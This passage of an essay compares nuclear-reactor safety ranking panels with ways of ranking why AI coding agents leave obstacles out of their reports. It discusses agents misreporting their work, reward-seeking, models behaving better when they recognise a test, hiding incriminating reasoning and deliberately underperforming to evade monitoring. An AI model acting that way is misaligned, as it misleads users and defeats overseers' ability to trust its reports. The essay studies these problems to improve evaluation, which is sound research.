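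Researchers could partly make up for this by removing every listed cause at once. If the agent still omitted the file in 8% of runs, the panels would have missed something, though the test, like an integral-effect test, would not identify the missing cause. An AI panel would have no conservation laws and, so far, very few fitted formulas. The lack of conservation laws is a smaller difference from reactor safety than it first appears, since those laws did not stop TRAC's developers from leaving out dissolved nitrogen, and most of the doubt about a system code's physics lies in its fitted formulas.

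Interactions can also change the ranks. An instruction to list all obstacles might have these effects on the omission rate:

| What the agent believes about its grader | Without the instruction | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| It checks only the program's tests | 30% | 28% |
| It also reads the final report | 25% | 4% |

The instruction would rank low in the first case and high in the second, so a single score for "instructions" would be wrong for at least one of them. Testing every pair among the seven causes, with 1,000 runs for each of the four combinations, would take 84,000 runs. That number is large but not unreasonable, given that OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Testing every combination of three or more causes would soon become impractical, so the panels would have to choose which ones to test.

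The definitions are less settled than those in reactor safety. OpenAI published the GPT-6 Astra card on 3 September 2026 and six days later renamed and revised its section on "metagaming", which is when a model reasons about how someone will grade or monitor it. In the revision, OpenAI stressed that the test detected only reasoning the model had written down. Højmark and colleagues distinguish reward-seeking from both metagaming and reward-hacking, which is the use of tricks to get a high score. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that people have not defined reward-seeking carefully enough, and that several similar motives are at least as plausible but carry different risks. Two panels could therefore give reward-seeking the same score while meaning different things by it. It would be safer to define each cause by the experiment that changes it, as the grader gap does for reward-seeking.

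The tests change as well. In September OpenAI's contents list included "Coding Deception" under tests of deception towards users. In October OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) listed "Blocker Deception" under the same heading. OpenAI warns that scores from different system cards are generally not directly comparable, though it reran GPT-6 Astra on some revised tests. The organisers of a ranking would need to freeze the test as well as the agent, and run any new version of the test on the old agent too.

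A more basic problem is that an AI panel's chosen model might have a successor before the panel finishes. OpenAI published those three cards, including the one for GPT-6.2, within eleven weeks, while the NRC's latest panel on fuel fragmentation worked from October to March. A workable exercise would have to rerun the interventions automatically on each new model and call the experts back only when a result moved by more than a set amount, perhaps 5 points. The panels would have to choose that number as arbitrarily as the NRC chose its 50°F threshold for errors in cooling models.

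### Agents that recognise a test

Cladding heats up in the same way whether or not anyone is measuring it. An AI agent may behave differently if it recognises a test. Suppose an agent omits the missing file 2% of the time when it recognises a test and 20% of the time otherwise, and it recognises 60% of the tests. The measured rate is:

0.6 × 2% + 0.4 × 20% = 9.2%

If its successor recognises 90% of the tests but is otherwise identical, the measured rate falls to 3.8%. The omission rate in real work is still 20%, assuming the agent does not mistake real work for a test. More runs would make the 3.8% figure more precise but bring it no closer to 20%. Mowshowitz suspects that something like this is already happening, and takes similar scores from a more capable model as a sign that developers are losing ground.

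Apollo Research, an independent evaluator that tested GPT-6 Astra before release, concluded that because the model had high evaluation awareness, its low rates of misbehaviour "do not provide substantial evidence about the model's alignment or misalignment" (quoted in Transformer, an AI news publication). Reading the model's written reasoning only partly solves this problem. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra was less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information in that reasoning, and that it could deliberately underperform without detection when testers pushed it to evade monitoring.

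The intervention on beliefs might be harder for a model to recognise, because the information comes from training instead of the test itself. One commenter on *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, the paper on the o3 experiments, wondered whether this works partly because nobody yet uses such measurements in training. If developers started doing this, models might learn to distrust planted documents too. The reply left that as an open research question but suggested that the technique could also measure other tendencies, such as flattering the user.

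Reactor engineers cannot collect data on hundreds of large pipe breaks in operating plants, but coding agents run into missing files all the time. With users' permission, a developer could search the logs of ordinary sessions for failed attempts to open a file, then check whether the agent's final report mentioned them. That would measure the omission rate at full scale, and comparing it with the rate in tests would show how much the tests understated it. The method works only for common behaviour that leaves a trace in the logs, so it would reveal little about rare sabotage or an agent that altered the logs.

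### Whether theories of training could supply predictions

Closure relations let a system code predict conditions that nobody has tested. An equivalent for AI would predict the omission rate from facts about training. The most direct attempt so far is Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 3 December 2026), which has co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. The paper introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning, and checks it on several training set-ups. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across many tasks, such as seeking reward.

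A much simpler selection model shows what a useful prediction might look like. Let p be the proportion of runs with an omission, and suppose each training update multiplies the odds, p/(1 − p), by the same factor:

odds after n updates = starting odds × eˢⁿ

where s measures how strongly the grader favours reports that omit the obstacle. If p starts at 5% and s is 0.02, then after 100 updates the odds are 7.4 times higher and p is about 28%. Researchers could estimate s from two early versions of a model, predict the rate in a later version and publish the prediction before measuring it. Success would be much stronger evidence than a formula fitted afterwards. But s would change if the developer replaced the grader or the mix of tasks, so the formula might fail outside the conditions that produced it, as closure relations do.

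*Physics of RL* uses a toy model to reach a similar conclusion about varied training. Even if reward-seeking reasoning is very unlikely at the start, it can dominate by the end if the tasks are varied enough. The variety needed rises roughly as a power law as the initial probability falls. If the exponent were one half, for example, making reward-seeking 100 times less likely at the start would be offset by making the tasks ten times more varied. A toy model cannot supply the exponent for a real system, and estimating it would first require a way to measure variety.

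There is better evidence that some aspects of training are predictable. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* reports regular patterns in how training changes a model's parameters, across 13 models and 10 training algorithms. By extrapolating from a short early period, the researchers made training up to 2.5 times faster while keeping more than 96% of the reasoning performance. This does not show that omission rates are predictable, because a model could keep nearly all its reasoning ability while its honesty changed a great deal.

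For now, these theories could help a panel choose candidates and predict the direction of some effects, but they cannot replace interventions on the model under study. The Olmo result would be a useful early test, because a good theory should be able to explain why reinforcement learning increased reward-seeking in o3 but apparently not in Olmo 3, preferably using training features that both teams could measure.

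### Better research priorities or false authority

A ranking could improve research even if many of its scores were wrong. Suppose both panels rated evaluation awareness high in importance and low in knowledge. A developer planning another thousand artificial missing-file tests would then have good reason to spend the money on logs of real sessions instead. Disagreement between the panels could be just as useful. If one panel attributed the agent's omissions to reward-seeking and the other to short reports, researchers could ask the agent for longer reports and see whether the omissions stopped. They might correct some mistaken ranks within a week, whereas in reactor safety a mistaken rank can survive for decades because the decisive test is expensive.

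People might treat the table as stronger evidence than it is. The NRC's panels had decades of experiments and well-established physics to draw on, yet their rankings conflicted and missed important processes. An AI table in the same format would look equally authoritative. A developer might cite a low rank as a reason to skip a test, or present the exercise as proof that it had considered every cause. The fire panel's scheme would also give the lowest research priority to a cause that ranked low only because nobody had studied it.

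The usual experts also have a stake in the outcome. Developers control access to the weights and employ many of the people who know these models best, and they could choose a scenario in which their model does well. Independent panels and secret test questions would reduce this problem, but evaluators would still lack any access that a developer refused to give.

The exercise looks worth trying as a way to choose experiments, but not as grounds for releasing a model. For choosing experiments, a ranking only has to be better than the present mixture of habit and individual judgement. A release decision requires estimates of how often the agent will mislead its users and how much harm that would do, and importance scores give neither. If a developer did use the table in a safety case, it should have to test an intervention on every cause it had set aside, using the model it planned to release,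 and show the results. That would be feasible for the missing file. For a rare attempt at sabotage, researchers might see too few cases to measure any effect, and the ranking would then depend almost entirely on the experts' judgement.
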